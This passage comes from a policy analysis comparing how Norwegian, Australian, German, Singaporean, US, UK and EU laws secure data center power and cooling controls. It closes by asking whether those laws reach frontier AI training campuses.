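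Norwegian operators must assess their risks, reassess them when they make changes that could affect security, and maintain a combination of barriers, detection and response. They must write and practise emergency plans. They also need procedures for access rights, logging, redundancy, maintenance and testing, which apply to information, information systems and *styringssystemer*. That word can mean control systems, which would include a BMS, but elsewhere the regulation uses it for the operator's security management system. "Control systems" is the more natural reading here because the word appears alongside "information systems". If that reading is right, Norway has a short but fairly useful list of requirements for cooling controls.

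Another Norwegian rule could affect power and cooling controls more directly. In a crisis, Nkom can order operators to run and maintain their services with staff and technology in Norway. Some vendors that support these controls remotely are presumably abroad, so an operator that has never run its chillers without the vendor's support center should probably test this in advance.

In Australia, a data center operator must adopt a written risk management program, keep it up to date and comply with it. In its guidance for the sector, CISC gives a loss of power after a natural disaster as an example of a risk, and asks operators to consider the effect on customers who depend on the site. It also tells them to consider harm to the country, where companies might previously have considered only their shareholders. This addresses the problem of colocation operators that protect only against the risks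 their customers ask about. Because operators must comply with their programs, one that commits to testing its generators every month and then doesn't has broken the law as well as its own policy.

Germany's KRITIS Umbrella Act has a broad exemption for the data center sector. The Act has required physical protection for critical facilities in ten sectors since March 17, 2026, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *KRITIS Umbrella Act now in effect* (2026). The official text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (2026), presents it as Germany's version of the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which also exempts data centers from its main duties. VSW-Bundesverband wants data centers to have physical protection duties despite the German exemption. For now, a critical data center's duties come mainly from cybersecurity law.

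### Inspections and penalties

IMDA can order an audit by an auditor that it approves or appoints, and can require the operator to fix what the audit finds. It can also suspend a licence for up to a year or revoke it. But closing a data center full of hospital and bank servers would cause the kind of outage the law is meant to prevent, so fines are a more credible threat. These depend on turnover in Singapore, so they may be modest for an international company. A company with turnover of S$10 billion worldwide and S$300 million in Singapore could be fined up to S$30 million, compared with S$400 million under the UK bill, which uses 4% of worldwide turnover.

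Norwegian operators must register their data centers, but the rule is "not a permit or approval scheme", Nkom's security director, Svein Scheie, told Datacenter Forum. The register is better than the one the UK plans. It includes each data center's location, the electrical capacity the operator has subscribed to, and its public sector customers, so Nkom can see which large sites serve hospitals or councils. Since July 2026 it has also included the building owner's name, according to CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026). That could help when a landlord and an operator each say the other is responsible for the chillers.

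Nkom first reviewed the industry in autumn 2025 and published the results in *Kartleggingstilsyn datasenter 2025* (2026). It selected 17 operators, including some that run in-house sites, and had them complete a general IT security questionnaire from the national security authority. The average score was 7.7 out of 10. Security culture scored highest, while servers and office computers, along with testing and security monitoring, had the most room for improvement.

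These scores are weak evidence about cooling controls because the operators assessed themselves, Nkom reviewed documents without inspecting sites, and no category in the questionnaire specifically covered operational technology. The low scores for monitoring are still a little worrying, since an operator that doesn't watch its servers closely is unlikely to notice a changed set point on a chiller. If Nkom can't get the answers it needs, it can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense.

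German officials have also considered how much of a site an audit should cover. BSI (2020) issued requirements for how operators of critical data centers define and document the scope of the regulated facility, which could stop an operator from leaving the chillers out of that scope. The Bundestag also raised the fines in the KRITIS Umbrella Act before passing it, and arranged for the registration of critical facilities to move from the BSI to the federal civil protection office.

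### The 60 MW site in Singapore and Norway

The hypothetical site, where an intruder overheats one hall through a contractor's account, is large enough for both countries' rules.

In Singapore, the operator would have to explain the insecure account and the interruption. It couldn't know yet whether it had to report the incident, because future regulations will define which disruptions count. IMDA could order an audit of the contractor's access. Tenants might not receive a formal notice, although the government has suggested it may later require operators to notify users of disruptions.

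In Norway, the operator would have to report "without undue delay" if the outage was a significant breach of the service's availability. The regulation sets no 24-hour deadline and no threshold for the length of the outage or the number of customers affected so, as in the UK, the operator could argue that losing a quarter of one site wasn't significant. It couldn't just blame the contractor, because operators must make sure anyone working for them follows the security rules. If staff had removed the intruder before the hall overheated, the operator might not have to report anything, since the duty covers incidents that have already caused a significant breach.

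### What specific rules achieve and what they cost

Compliance with a specific rule is easier to check than compliance with a general one. An inspector can find out in a few minutes whether a 12 MW site has a licence or whether an operator has registered its location. Deciding whether the site's cooling is "appropriate and proportionate" takes an engineer, and the operator can hire another engineer to dispute the finding. Specific rules also make competition fairer, because when a rule requires a second chiller, each operator knows that its rivals have to buy one too.

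The main drawback of specific rules is that they become outdated as designs change. A rule requiring operators to test their central UPS every month would have made sense for almost any large data center a few years ago, but some newer AI designs have no central UPS. An operator using one of these designs would have to ask for an exemption, and the batteries in its racks might go untested.

Norway deliberately chose flexible rules, which set a goal and leave the method open. The Norwegian Government's consultation paper *Forslag til endringer i datasenterforskriften* (2025) argues that such rules can keep up with changing threats, but acknowledges that they demand a lot from companies and from the authorities that guide and supervise them. It reports that most members of the parliamentary committee that examined the Act also wanted flexible rules, and that a majority asked for proportionate,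 unbureaucratic requirements. Flexible rules need skilled inspectors, but Nkom's first review relied on operators to assess themselves.

Singapore's compromise seems better in principle because Parliament has fixed which data centers need a licence, while IMDA can put the technical requirements in codes that it can amend without new legislation or waive for a particular operator. A code could require spare cooling in air-cooled halls and something different in liquid-cooled ones. For now, operators are designing buildings without knowing the requirements. Two MPs also asked whether older data centers would get help with upgrades. If the codes are as general as the four duties, operators will need a licence but still won't know how many chillers they must install.

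## Are US data centers critical infrastructure, and what binds their operators?

Most large American data centers belong to a critical infrastructure sector, which brings their operators advice and contacts but few legal duties. No federal law in force sets general security requirements for the computers that run a data center's power and cooling. Operators have narrower duties that depend on their customers, grid connection and state. Two federal rules awaiting approval would add duties on incident reporting and grid stability, but neither would require operators to secure cooling equipment such as chillers.

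### The definition and the 16 sectors

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition has no size threshold, and one data center could meet it even if a neighboring one doesn't.

In practice, officials work with sectors. National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden signed in April 2024, kept a list of 16 that dates from 2013:

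- chemicals, critical manufacturing, and the defense industrial base
- energy, dams, nuclear facilities, and water and wastewater
- communications, information technology, and financial services
- healthcare, emergency services, and food and agriculture
- transportation, commercial facilities, and government services and facilities

Data centers have no sector of their own. They fall mainly under information technology, and under communications when they house telecoms networks. A bank's own data center could equally count as part of financial services. In pandemic guidance from 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads federal work on protecting infrastructure, listed data center staff among essential workers and specifically included heating, cooling and electrical engineers. That guidance was advisory too.

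NSM-22 has been under review since March 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to recommend which critical infrastructure policies to revise or replace. He also wanted to move from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one. The EU's NIS2 directive, by contrast, is based on an all-hazards approach. A new memorandum could reorganize the critical infrastructure sectors, but a president generally needs a statute to impose security duties on private companies.

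### What sector membership brings

Each sector has a lead federal agency, and CISA is the lead for both information technology and communications. Companies can get threat warnings, assessments and help during an incident, and they can share information through industry groups, but all of this is voluntary.

CISA also publishes voluntary cybersecurity performance goals for all the sectors, and these are more specific about OT than anything in the UK's bill. In the first edition, from 2022, CISA asked organisations to change default passwords, keep OT off the public internet unless it needs to be there, and use multi-factor authentication for remote access to OT, including vendors' and maintenance accounts. Multi-factor authentication would have made the hypothetical cooling attack much harder, but no rule required the operator to use it.

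CISA's help depends on its capacity, which has been uncertain. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security closed the council that let companies and officials discuss infrastructure risks in private. In September 2026, CISA was setting up a new structure for working with industry and was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller (2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). An operator with a good contact at the agency in 2024 may have had to find a new one.

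### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The law will require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The duty will apply only to organisations in one of the 16 sectors, so sector membership will then matter legally.

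The duty can't start until CISA issues a final rule. SC Media reported that the agency missed its statutory deadline and that a shutdown of its parent department caused further delay. CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The White House budget office reviews major rules before agencies publish them, and the law firm Wiley told companies in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that this review was their last chance to seek changes. The rule was still pending on November 10, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added more detail about attackers' techniques to its incident form.

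The reporting deadlines are fixed, but Paubox notes that which companies must report is still undecided. The best guide is CISA's draft of April 2024, which would cover any company in a critical infrastructure sector that is too big to count as a small business under federal standards. For data hosting, that means annual receipts of more than $40 million. Smaller companies would also have to report in some cases, such as when they supply IT to the federal government. The draft would also cover makers, vendors and integrators of OT hardware and software whatever their size, so a small firm that installs building management systems might have to report a break-in at its own offices.

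The law defines information systems to include industrial controls such as SCADA systems and programmable logic controllers, so it covers an intrusion into a building management system as well as one into an email server. Under the draft, an incident would be substantial if it seriously affected the safety and resilience of operational systems or disrupted the company's ability to deliver its services. An intrusion through a compromised managed service provider could also be reportable, even without an outage.

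But CIRCIA covers only unauthorised acts against computers, and only when those acts cause actual harm. It doesn't cover a compressor that wears out in a heatwave, or an intruder whom staff block at the login page. None of the three Singapore outages that led to that country's new law would obviously have been reportable.

CIRCIA also doesn't require companies to secure anything. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Attorney General to go to court. The law limits how regulators can use a report against the company that sent it, which makes honest reporting more likely. But a report of a badly protected chiller won't lead to an order to protect it.

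### Grid reliability standards and large computing loads

The American power industry has binding security rules for control systems, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC, the grid reliability organisation, develops them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Breaking one can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The standards cover access to control systems, background checks, physical security and incident response. They would probably make data center controls much more secure, but they bind only companies on NERC's register, and most data center operators aren't on it.

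A NERC working group's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) found that no reliability standard requires large electricity users to keep intruders or malicious insiders out of their operational systems. These users also don't have to report security events to grid authorities. The group was concerned about the effect on the grid, because an intruder with control of a large site could make the site's demand rise too quickly or oscillate, and a coordinated attack could disconnect several sites at once.

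The sudden loss of data center demand in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, suggests how large the effect could be, although it wasn't an attack. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, puts the loss at about 3,800 MW, higher than Texas RE's estimate.

Six days earlier, in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC had directed NERC to file new standards for computing loads by December 31, along with rules for registering their owners. FERC acted because NERC had documented several disturbances in which such loads caused or contributed to instability. The order doesn't mention cybersecurity.

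NERC first proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts and have over 1 MW of IT load, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. After objections and comments, NERC (2026) revised the proposal in August, creating two categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. It also raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, which removes many ordinary colocation sites. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the new standards passed their final industry ballot in October with those thresholds. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. They won't bind anyone until FERC approves them.

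The definition covers in-house sites as well as colocation, and it names AI training as one of the uses that count. It is therefore wider than NIS2's, which excludes companies that run data centers only for themselves. As Meier describes the August drafts, there are three standards:

- **CLO-001** requires studies before a site connects, and data for computer models of how it behaves. The data must include the settings that decide when the site trips off the grid and how it recovers. Owners must update it at least every 13 months and document that the model matches the installed equipment.
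- **CLO-002** requires owners to supply operating data and follow grid operators' instructions. Site operators must be reachable by voice and train staff to handle spoken instructions.
- **CLO-003** requires recorders on circuit breakers and main transformers, and a process for developing protection settings.

These rules do apply to the power controls. An operator that has to document its relay and UPS settings will know what they should be, so it can more easily notice if somebody changes one. The breaker recordings could help investigators after an attack. But as drafted, the standards require an operator only to record its settings, not to restrict who can change them, so an operator could use a shared password on its switchgear and still comply with all three.

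Cooling controls are even further from being regulated by NERC. A changed chiller setting that slowly overheats one hall hardly affects the grid, so NERC has little reason to regulate it. According to Meier, NERC's next project, on how sites behave during grid disturbances, will consider how to treat cooling load. That could produce rules on whether chillers stay running when the voltage drops. A separate proposal would require operators to report unexpected behaviour at their sites and find its cause.

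Security standards for data centers may come later. A May 2026 presentation from WECC (2026), which oversees reliability in the western grid, listed critical infrastructure protection (CIP) among topics for "Phase 2 & Beyond?". NERC's working group on large loads has since passed the subject to a security group, and NERC must give FERC a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC can't bind a company that isn't on its register, so a data center's operator must be registered before the CIP standards can apply to it. Registration alone won't be enough, because each standard lists the kinds of company it covers, and the new categories would have to be added.

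Until then, there is only advice. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), published in April, has a chapter on physical and cyber security, but Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes NERC's guideline as non-binding. NERC also issued an alert about computing loads in May. The alert went to grid companies already on the register, and they had to report their progress by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). It affected data centers only through what those companies then asked of them.

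Regional grid operators are adding their own conditions. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, proposed requirements for loads above 50 MW, with a special class for those that include at least 25 MW of IT demand (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). This class would let MISO apply some requirements only to data centers.

### Power plants on the site

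On-site generation can already bring a data center company under the CIP standards. The owner of a plant that connects to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more normally has to register with NERC if a single unit exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts) or the whole plant exceeds 75 MVA. Generators on the customer's side of the meter are excluded if they send no more than 75 MVA to the grid and the site has standby power arrangements. Ordinary backup diesel generators are therefore excluded, but a gas plant built to run an AI campus and sell its surplus power might be covered.

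NERC's CIP standards on physical security and incident response list generator owners among the companies they cover, although NERC's gap assessment says they don't apply to generators. The detailed requirements in these two standards apply mainly to systems that NERC ranks as high or medium impact, and a power plant usually needs about 1,500 MW to reach medium impact. The assessment is right that a third standard, CIP-014, which covers the protection of substations, doesn't apply to generators.

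Most on-site plants would be low impact, with lighter duties, but those duties are growing. In March 2026, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which adds requirements to authenticate remote users of low-impact systems and detect malicious communications (Federal Register, 2026). On a single campus, the law could then require protection for the turbine's remote-access account but not for the chillers a hundred meters away, even though the servers depend on both.

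### Federal contracts

The most detailed American requirements for power and cooling come from the government as a customer. Cloud services that federal agencies use normally need authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud computing. FedRAMP bases its requirements on NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Several of those controls concern the building:

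- emergency shutoff, with a switch that authorised staff can reach and others can't misuse (PE-10)
- emergency power, enough for an orderly shutdown or a move to a longer-lasting supply (PE-11)
- temperature and humidity, which the provider must keep within set levels and monitor (PE-14)

FedRAMP has told providers to set their temperature levels according to guidelines from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. This is more specific than the EU's annex, under which operators choose their own thresholds. The catalogue also has strong rules on remote maintenance, including authentication and records of each session.

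It is hard to decide where the cloud service ends. An assessor examines the systems inside an agreed boundary, which often covers the servers and software but not the landlord's BMS. The provider can then satisfy PE-14 by showing that the hall stays at the right temperature, without anyone checking who can change it. A colocation operator usually isn't a cloud service itself, so its only FedRAMP duties are those its tenant puts in the lease. FedRAMP could fix much of this by asking providers to include building controls in the boundary wherever changing them could stop the service.

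Defense contracts do less to protect power and cooling controls, although they look stricter. Contractors that handle sensitive unclassified military information must follow another NIST document, SP 800-171, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. NIST designed that document to keep information confidential, so it left out the controls on emergency shutoff, emergency power and temperature. Coming rules would extend NIST standards and 72-hour breach reports to federal contractors that hold sensitive data more generally, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). Those rules also focus on protecting information, so a company could comply fully and still lose its servers to an attacker with a stolen login for the cooling system.

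The government has stronger rules for its own buildings. The Defense Department has a design standard for the cybersecurity of building control systems. In late 2023, Congress also told the White House budget office to set minimum requirements for new federal data centers, including protection against power failures. That law was due to expire in autumn 2026.

### Investors and banks

Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require companies with shares on US stock markets to tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Privately owned operators have no such duty. The rules define information systems to include physical infrastructure that electronic systems control, so an attack through a BMS could count. An incident is material if it would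 matter to a reasonable investor, and overheating in one hall probably wouldn't for a company with hundreds of sites.

Bank regulators have a rule that fits data centers better. Since 2022, companies that provide certain services to banks have had to notify those banks as soon as possible of a computer incident that has disrupted the services, or is likely to disrupt them, for four hours or more. The rule covers accidents as well as attacks, so a cooling failure can trigger it. However, the rule requires only a notice, and it is unclear how many colocation landlords count as bank service providers.

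### Texas and other states

Texas has gone further than most states, again because of concerns about the grid. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new sites that need 75 MW or more. Their owners must disclose their backup generators to the grid operator, ERCOT. When ERCOT is about to cut off customers in an emergency, it can require these sites to reduce their demand or switch to their own generators. Sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that allows them to be disconnected remotely.

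ERCOT has adopted a separate rule, NOGRR282, on how large computing loads must behave during voltage or frequency disturbances, and a NERC working group wants to use it as the baseline for a national rule, according to Texas RE. A data center may have to change its UPS settings to comply with NOGRR282. Texas law therefore regulates a site's power controls more closely than any federal rule in force.

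None of this is a security requirement, and remote disconnection adds a small risk. An intruder who gained control of the disconnection equipment could cut a whole campus off the grid with one command. The site's generators should then take over, if it has enough of them. Texas should probably have set minimum protections for the equipment in the law that required it.

Other states mostly regulate the loss of personal data. Every state requires companies to tell people when somebody steals certain information about them, but these laws don't apply to an attack on a chiller, which doesn't take such information.

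### The 60 MW site in the United States

Federal criminal law clearly covers the intruder who uses a contractor's account to overheat one hall of the hypothetical site. The table shows how far each main rule applies to the operator.

| Source | Would it cover the site? | Would it require protection for the cooling account? | Would the operator have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Probably, once the final rule takes effect | No | Possibly, within 72 hours |
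| NERC's computing load standards | Yes, if FERC approves them and the site connects at 100 kilovolts or more | No | No, under the August drafts |
| Texas's large-load law | Only if the site is new and needs 75 MW or more | No | No |
| FedRAMP | Only through a cloud tenant with federal customers | Only if the BMS is inside the assessed boundary | The tenant might |
| Securities rules | Only if the operator is a listed company | No | Only if the incident is material |
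| Bank service rule | Only if the operator provides covered services to banks | No | Probably not, because the outage lasted less than four hours |

The Texas threshold counts the whole site's demand, so a site can reach it even if its computers alone use less. A site with 60 MW of IT load needs 78 MW and falls within the law if cooling and other equipment add 30%, but it needs only 72 MW and falls outside the law if they add 20%. A more efficient cooling system could therefore bring a site below the threshold.

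If rents were similar to those in the EU example, the site's revenue would be about $72 million a year, well above the small-business limit in the draft CIRCIA rule. The operator could argue that a 90-minute incident in a quarter of one site was too minor to count as substantial. That argument is weaker if the contractor whose account was used counts as a managed service provider, because a break-in through such a company could be reportable in itself.

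The timing would differ from Europe's. CIRCIA's 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes that a reportable cyber incident has happened. If the hall overheats at 2 p.m. on Monday and staff find the intruder at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, the report is due on Saturday afternoon. Under NIS2, the early warning would have been due on Tuesday, the day before staff found the intruder.

The effect on the grid would be very small, because the hall and its cooling draw about 20 MW, around half a percent of the demand that was lost in Virginia in July.

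Tenants' contracts probably matter more to the operator than any of these rules. A large tenant can demand multi-factor authentication on the BMS, inspect the system and claim compensation for an outage. A small tenant usually has to accept the operator's terms. The public has no say in the contracts, even if an ambulance dispatch system runs in the hall.

### Federal policy since 2025

Recent presidents have treated data centers mainly as something to build quickly. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers, with security measures among the conditions. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one meant to speed up permits. The new order covers projects that add at least 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million, among others, and sets no general security standard for them.

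America's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended technical standards for high-security AI data centers, which defense and intelligence agencies would develop with NIST and industry. These standards were for military and intelligence use, so a commercial site would meet them only if it wanted that business. The plan also called for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the energy and telecoms systems that support AI, and for a new center to share threat information about AI. The plan's recommendations do not bind data center operators.

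In the defense budget law of December 2025, Congress ordered a security framework for AI systems that the military buys. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to exempt power suppliers from federal electricity regulation if they serve large new customers entirely off the grid. There is a fair case for the exemption, since an off-grid plant can't destabilise the grid. But for non-nuclear plants, that regulation is also the main federal source of binding security rules for their controls, and an off-grid campus depends completely on its own plant.

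### Arguments over a separate sector

The case for giving data centers their own sector is that they now belong to the information technology sector, whose planning has concentrated on functions such as software, internet routing and domain names. Data center operators worry about physical problems with transformers, generator fuel and water. A separate sector could bring operators, utilities and equipment makers together on those problems. It might also lead CISA to base reporting criteria for data centers on megawatts or on the services that depend on them, instead of the revenue test in its CIRCIA draft.

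However, a sector is an administrative category that brings a lead agency and a plan. The UK's experience shows that designation without duties does little for a BMS. A separate sector would overlap with existing ones, because a bank's data center would sit in two sectors and a telecoms company's in three. It would also need staff at an agency that has only just begun to refill its posts. Before issuing NSM-22, the White House heard similar arguments for making space a sector, but it kept the list at 16.

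The arguments against a separate sector are stronger for now. CISA could create a data center group within the information technology sector and get most of the benefits of coordination without a new lead agency or a new plan. Operators would still lack a security duty, but Congress could impose one on data centers above a certain size, whatever their sector. It could also choose a regulator that understands industrial controls. FERC and NERC already do, but their legal purpose is to protect the grid, so Congress would have to give them a new purpose before they could order an operator to protect its tenants from a bad set point.

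## Do these laws reach frontier AI campuses?

The UK's bill would cover practically any frontier AI campus, a site of one or more very large data centers used mainly to train or run the most capable models. EU law covers a campus that a landlord or cloud company runs, but may not cover one that an AI developer owns and runs for itself. No US law in force sets general security duties for the power and cooling of any of these campuses. Even where a duty exists, most tests for a serious incident depend on whether a service was interrupted, and stopping a training run may not interrupt one.

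### Three ways to run a 500 MW campus

Suppose a campus has 500 MW of rated IT load and mainly trains AI models. The whole of the UK has about 2,000 MW of data center capacity, according to Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, so one such campus would equal a quarter of it. It could be:

- an in-house campus, which an AI developer owns and runs for itself
- a leased campus, which a landlord or specialist cloud company runs for one AI developer
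- a cloud campus, where a large cloud company trains its own models and rents computing to customers

The table shows who would have a legal duty to secure the power and cooling controls.

| | UK, if the bill becomes law | EU, under NIS2 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house campus | The developer | Possibly nobody; the developer, if something else it does falls under NIS2 | Nobody |
| Leased campus | Whoever provides the building with its power and cooling, usually the landlord | The landlord or the specialist cloud company | Nobody |
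| Cloud campus | The cloud company | The cloud company | Nobody in general; the cloud company for some federal services |

### The UK column

The in-house campus is an enterprise site under the bill as DSIT introduced it, because it exists solely to provide IT services for the developer's own business. It is fifty times the threshold for such sites, so the bill would clearly cover it. The government intended to cover sites this large. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that "very large enterprise centres" would have to manage their risks and report to Ofcom, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026).

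Selling access to a model might take the campus out of the enterprise category. A developer could argue that the site still serves only its own business, much as a bank's data center does when customers use the bank's app. Ofcom could reply that customers are buying IT services from the site, so serving the developer's own business is no longer its sole purpose. The bill doesn't settle this. The answer doesn't matter for the 500 MW campus, which is above the threshold either way, but it would for a 5 MW site that runs models for paying customers. Ofcom could regulate the smaller site automatically only if it wasn't an enterprise site.

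The bill's 1 MW threshold applies to every data center service that isn't provided on an enterprise basis, including a leased campus with one tenant. Gowling WLG describes colocation data centers as hosting multiple clients, but the bill doesn't use the word "colocation" and sets no minimum number of tenants. It is less clear who provides the service when a landlord hands over a finished building and the tenant runs the chillers. The landlord provides the structure and the tenant manages it, so Ofcom might have to treat both as providers or choose between them.

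The cloud company would have two sets of duties, to Ofcom for the building and to the Information Commission for the cloud service. The bill's definition of cloud computing excludes services a company provides solely for its own use. The halls where the company trains its own models may therefore fall outside the cloud duties, but Ofcom would still regulate the building they are in.

It is also unclear whether selling access to a model is itself a regulated digital service. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the definition included large language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament's list from August. If selling access is regulated, the developer would also have duties to the Information Commission, but Ofcom's authority over the building wouldn't change.

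### The EU column

NIS2's data center rules leave out data centers that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so they probably don't cover an AI developer's in-house training campus. But NIS2's main security duty extends to the systems an organisation uses for its own operations. On a plain reading, a developer that falls under NIS2 for any other reason must therefore secure its campus too.

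If NIS2 covers an AI developer, the most likely reason is that the developer sells access to its models. The directive defines cloud computing as a service that gives customers on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable pool of shareable computing resources, and a recital includes software as a service. A developer that lets businesses run their own customised copies of a model looks like a cloud provider. One that sells only chatbot subscriptions is a harder case, because its users don't administer any computing resources. The directive doesn't mention access to AI models, so national authorities could reasonably disagree.

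A developer that generates its own electricity, for example with gas turbines, could also fall under NIS2, because the directive lists electricity producers as a category and sets no minimum output for them. The legislators were presumably thinking of power companies, and an authority might hesitate to regulate an AI laboratory as one.

On the leased campus, a landlord that houses the developer's servers provides a data center service and has the duty. A specialist cloud company that owns both the building and the servers isn't housing anyone else's equipment, so it would normally fall under NIS2 as a cloud provider instead. If it has only one customer, it could argue that its computing pool isn't shared and so isn't a cloud, but it would then look like a managed service provider, which NIS2 also covers.

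These laws most clearly reach a campus run by a cloud provider, because the provider's security duty covers the systems it uses for its own operations, including the training halls.

### The US column

In the United States, none of the three arrangements creates a general duty to secure power and cooling. NERC's proposed standards for computing loads would apply to all three, because coverage depends on the site's size and grid connection. The 500 MW campus is ten times the proposed threshold. But the drafts only require companies to document their protection settings, not to secure them. On a leased campus, one company might register as the load's owner and another as its operator, so the company that documents the settings may not be the one that takes the grid operator's calls.

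The exception in the table is a cloud company that needs FedRAMP authorisation because it sells to federal agencies. The assessed boundary may include the halls that run federal services but exclude the training halls beside them, even if they all share a chiller plant.

### How duties divide on a leased campus

Leased campuses have the most complicated division of duties. One campus might have a landlord that owns the building, a specialist cloud company that owns the servers, an AI developer that rents all the computing, a power company that runs an on-site gas plant, and a contractor that maintains the BMS remotely.

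| Company | Equipment it controls | UK bill | NIS2 | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Switchgear, chillers, BMS | Security and reporting | Security and reporting | Grid settings data, if FERC approves the standards |
| Specialist cloud company | Servers, rack batteries, coolant distribution units | Security and reporting, probably | Security and reporting | Incident reports, once CIRCIA's rule is final |
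| AI developer | Training software | None from renting alone | None from renting alone | Incident reports, probably, once CIRCIA's rule is final |
| Power company | Gas plant | Usually none | Security and reporting, if at least medium-sized | Grid security standards, if the plant has to register |
| Controls contractor | Remote access to the BMS | Probably none | Security and reporting, if at least medium-sized and a managed service provider | Incident reports, under CIRCIA's 2024 draft |

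UK law could most easily fail to cover the equipment closest to the chips. With liquid cooling, a coolant distribution unit with its own controller stands near the racks. If the specialist cloud company owns that unit, the company's duties as a cloud or managed service provider probably cover it. But if the developer rents an empty hall and installs its own units, the landlord can say that they belong to the tenant's computers, not to the landlord's service. The bill defines a "structure" to include part of a building, so a developer that manages a hall of 10 MW or more, including some of its cooling, might be running an enterprise data center inside the landlord's. That reading would give the developer its own duty, but it isn't obvious, so Ofcom should confirm it in guidance.

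The gas plant is a more serious problem. The UK's NIS Regulations generally cover electricity generators in Great Britain only if they and their affiliates together have at least 2,000 MW of capacity, so a plant that serves one campus would usually be too small. The landlord would have to manage the risk because its service relies on the plant, but a contract might be its only means of controlling the plant's passwords. According to Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, the government will let "exceptionally strategic" data centers use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Until they are connected, these sites have no grid supply to fall back on if someone shuts down the turbines.

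Ofcom could try to designate the power company as a critical supplier, but only if disruption to the data center was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or everyday life. That is easy to show for a site full of bank and hospital servers but much harder for one that only trains a model. Ofcom's authority over suppliers may therefore be weakest at the sites most likely to have their own power plants.

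The controls contractor is probably outside the UK rules as well. DSIT's explanatory notes, in a copy published by the Northern Ireland Assembly (2025), give the example of a company that remotely manages the IT systems used to monitor OT, which would be a managed service provider, and of one that provides industrial controls such as SCADA without managing IT, which wouldn't. A contractor that maintains the BMS server is closer to the first example, and one that adjusts chillers through that server is closer to the second, but the same technician may do both on one visit.

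In UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed extending the critical supplier rules to companies that supply an operator through intermediaries, if the operator "materially depends" on those companies. This would have let Ofcom consider subcontractors, such as a controls manufacturer that deals only with the main maintenance company. But the amendment replaced only the requirement of direct supply, so Ofcom would still have had to show a significant impact on the economy or everyday life.

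### An outage that no customer notices

These laws grew out of concern for hospitals, banks and water supplies, and they mostly measure harm by the disruption of services that other people use. A training run has no users, which is a deeper objection to relying on these laws for AI campuses.

An attack on cooling may have a larger physical effect at a training campus than at an ordinary colocation site. When one of four colocation halls overheats, tenants in the other three carry on. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so losing one hall can halt the work in all four. The developer then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Losing the work since that checkpoint and the time the chips stood idle delays the finished model a little, but it doesn't take down any ambulance service or payment system.

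An intruder could delay a training run for weeks without shutting anything down. Chips slow themselves down when they get too hot, and a synchronised run can go only as fast as its slowest chips. Raising the coolant temperature by a few degrees in one hall could therefore slow the whole run, and staff might blame faulty hardware.

The strength of this objection depends on what each law counts as the service. For a data center operator in the UK or the EU, the service is the building with its power and cooling. Losing the cooling in a hall interrupts that service, whether the servers were processing payments or training a model. A landlord in the EU would therefore have to report a hall that had only limited service for more than an hour, even if the hall had a single tenant.

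Whether UK law reaches frontier AI campuses depends on regulations that ministers haven't written. If ministers copied the bill's factors for other essential services, which include the number of users and the geographical area affected, a 500 MW campus would look unimportant because it has one user in one place. They could avoid this by adding a factor for computing capacity lost.

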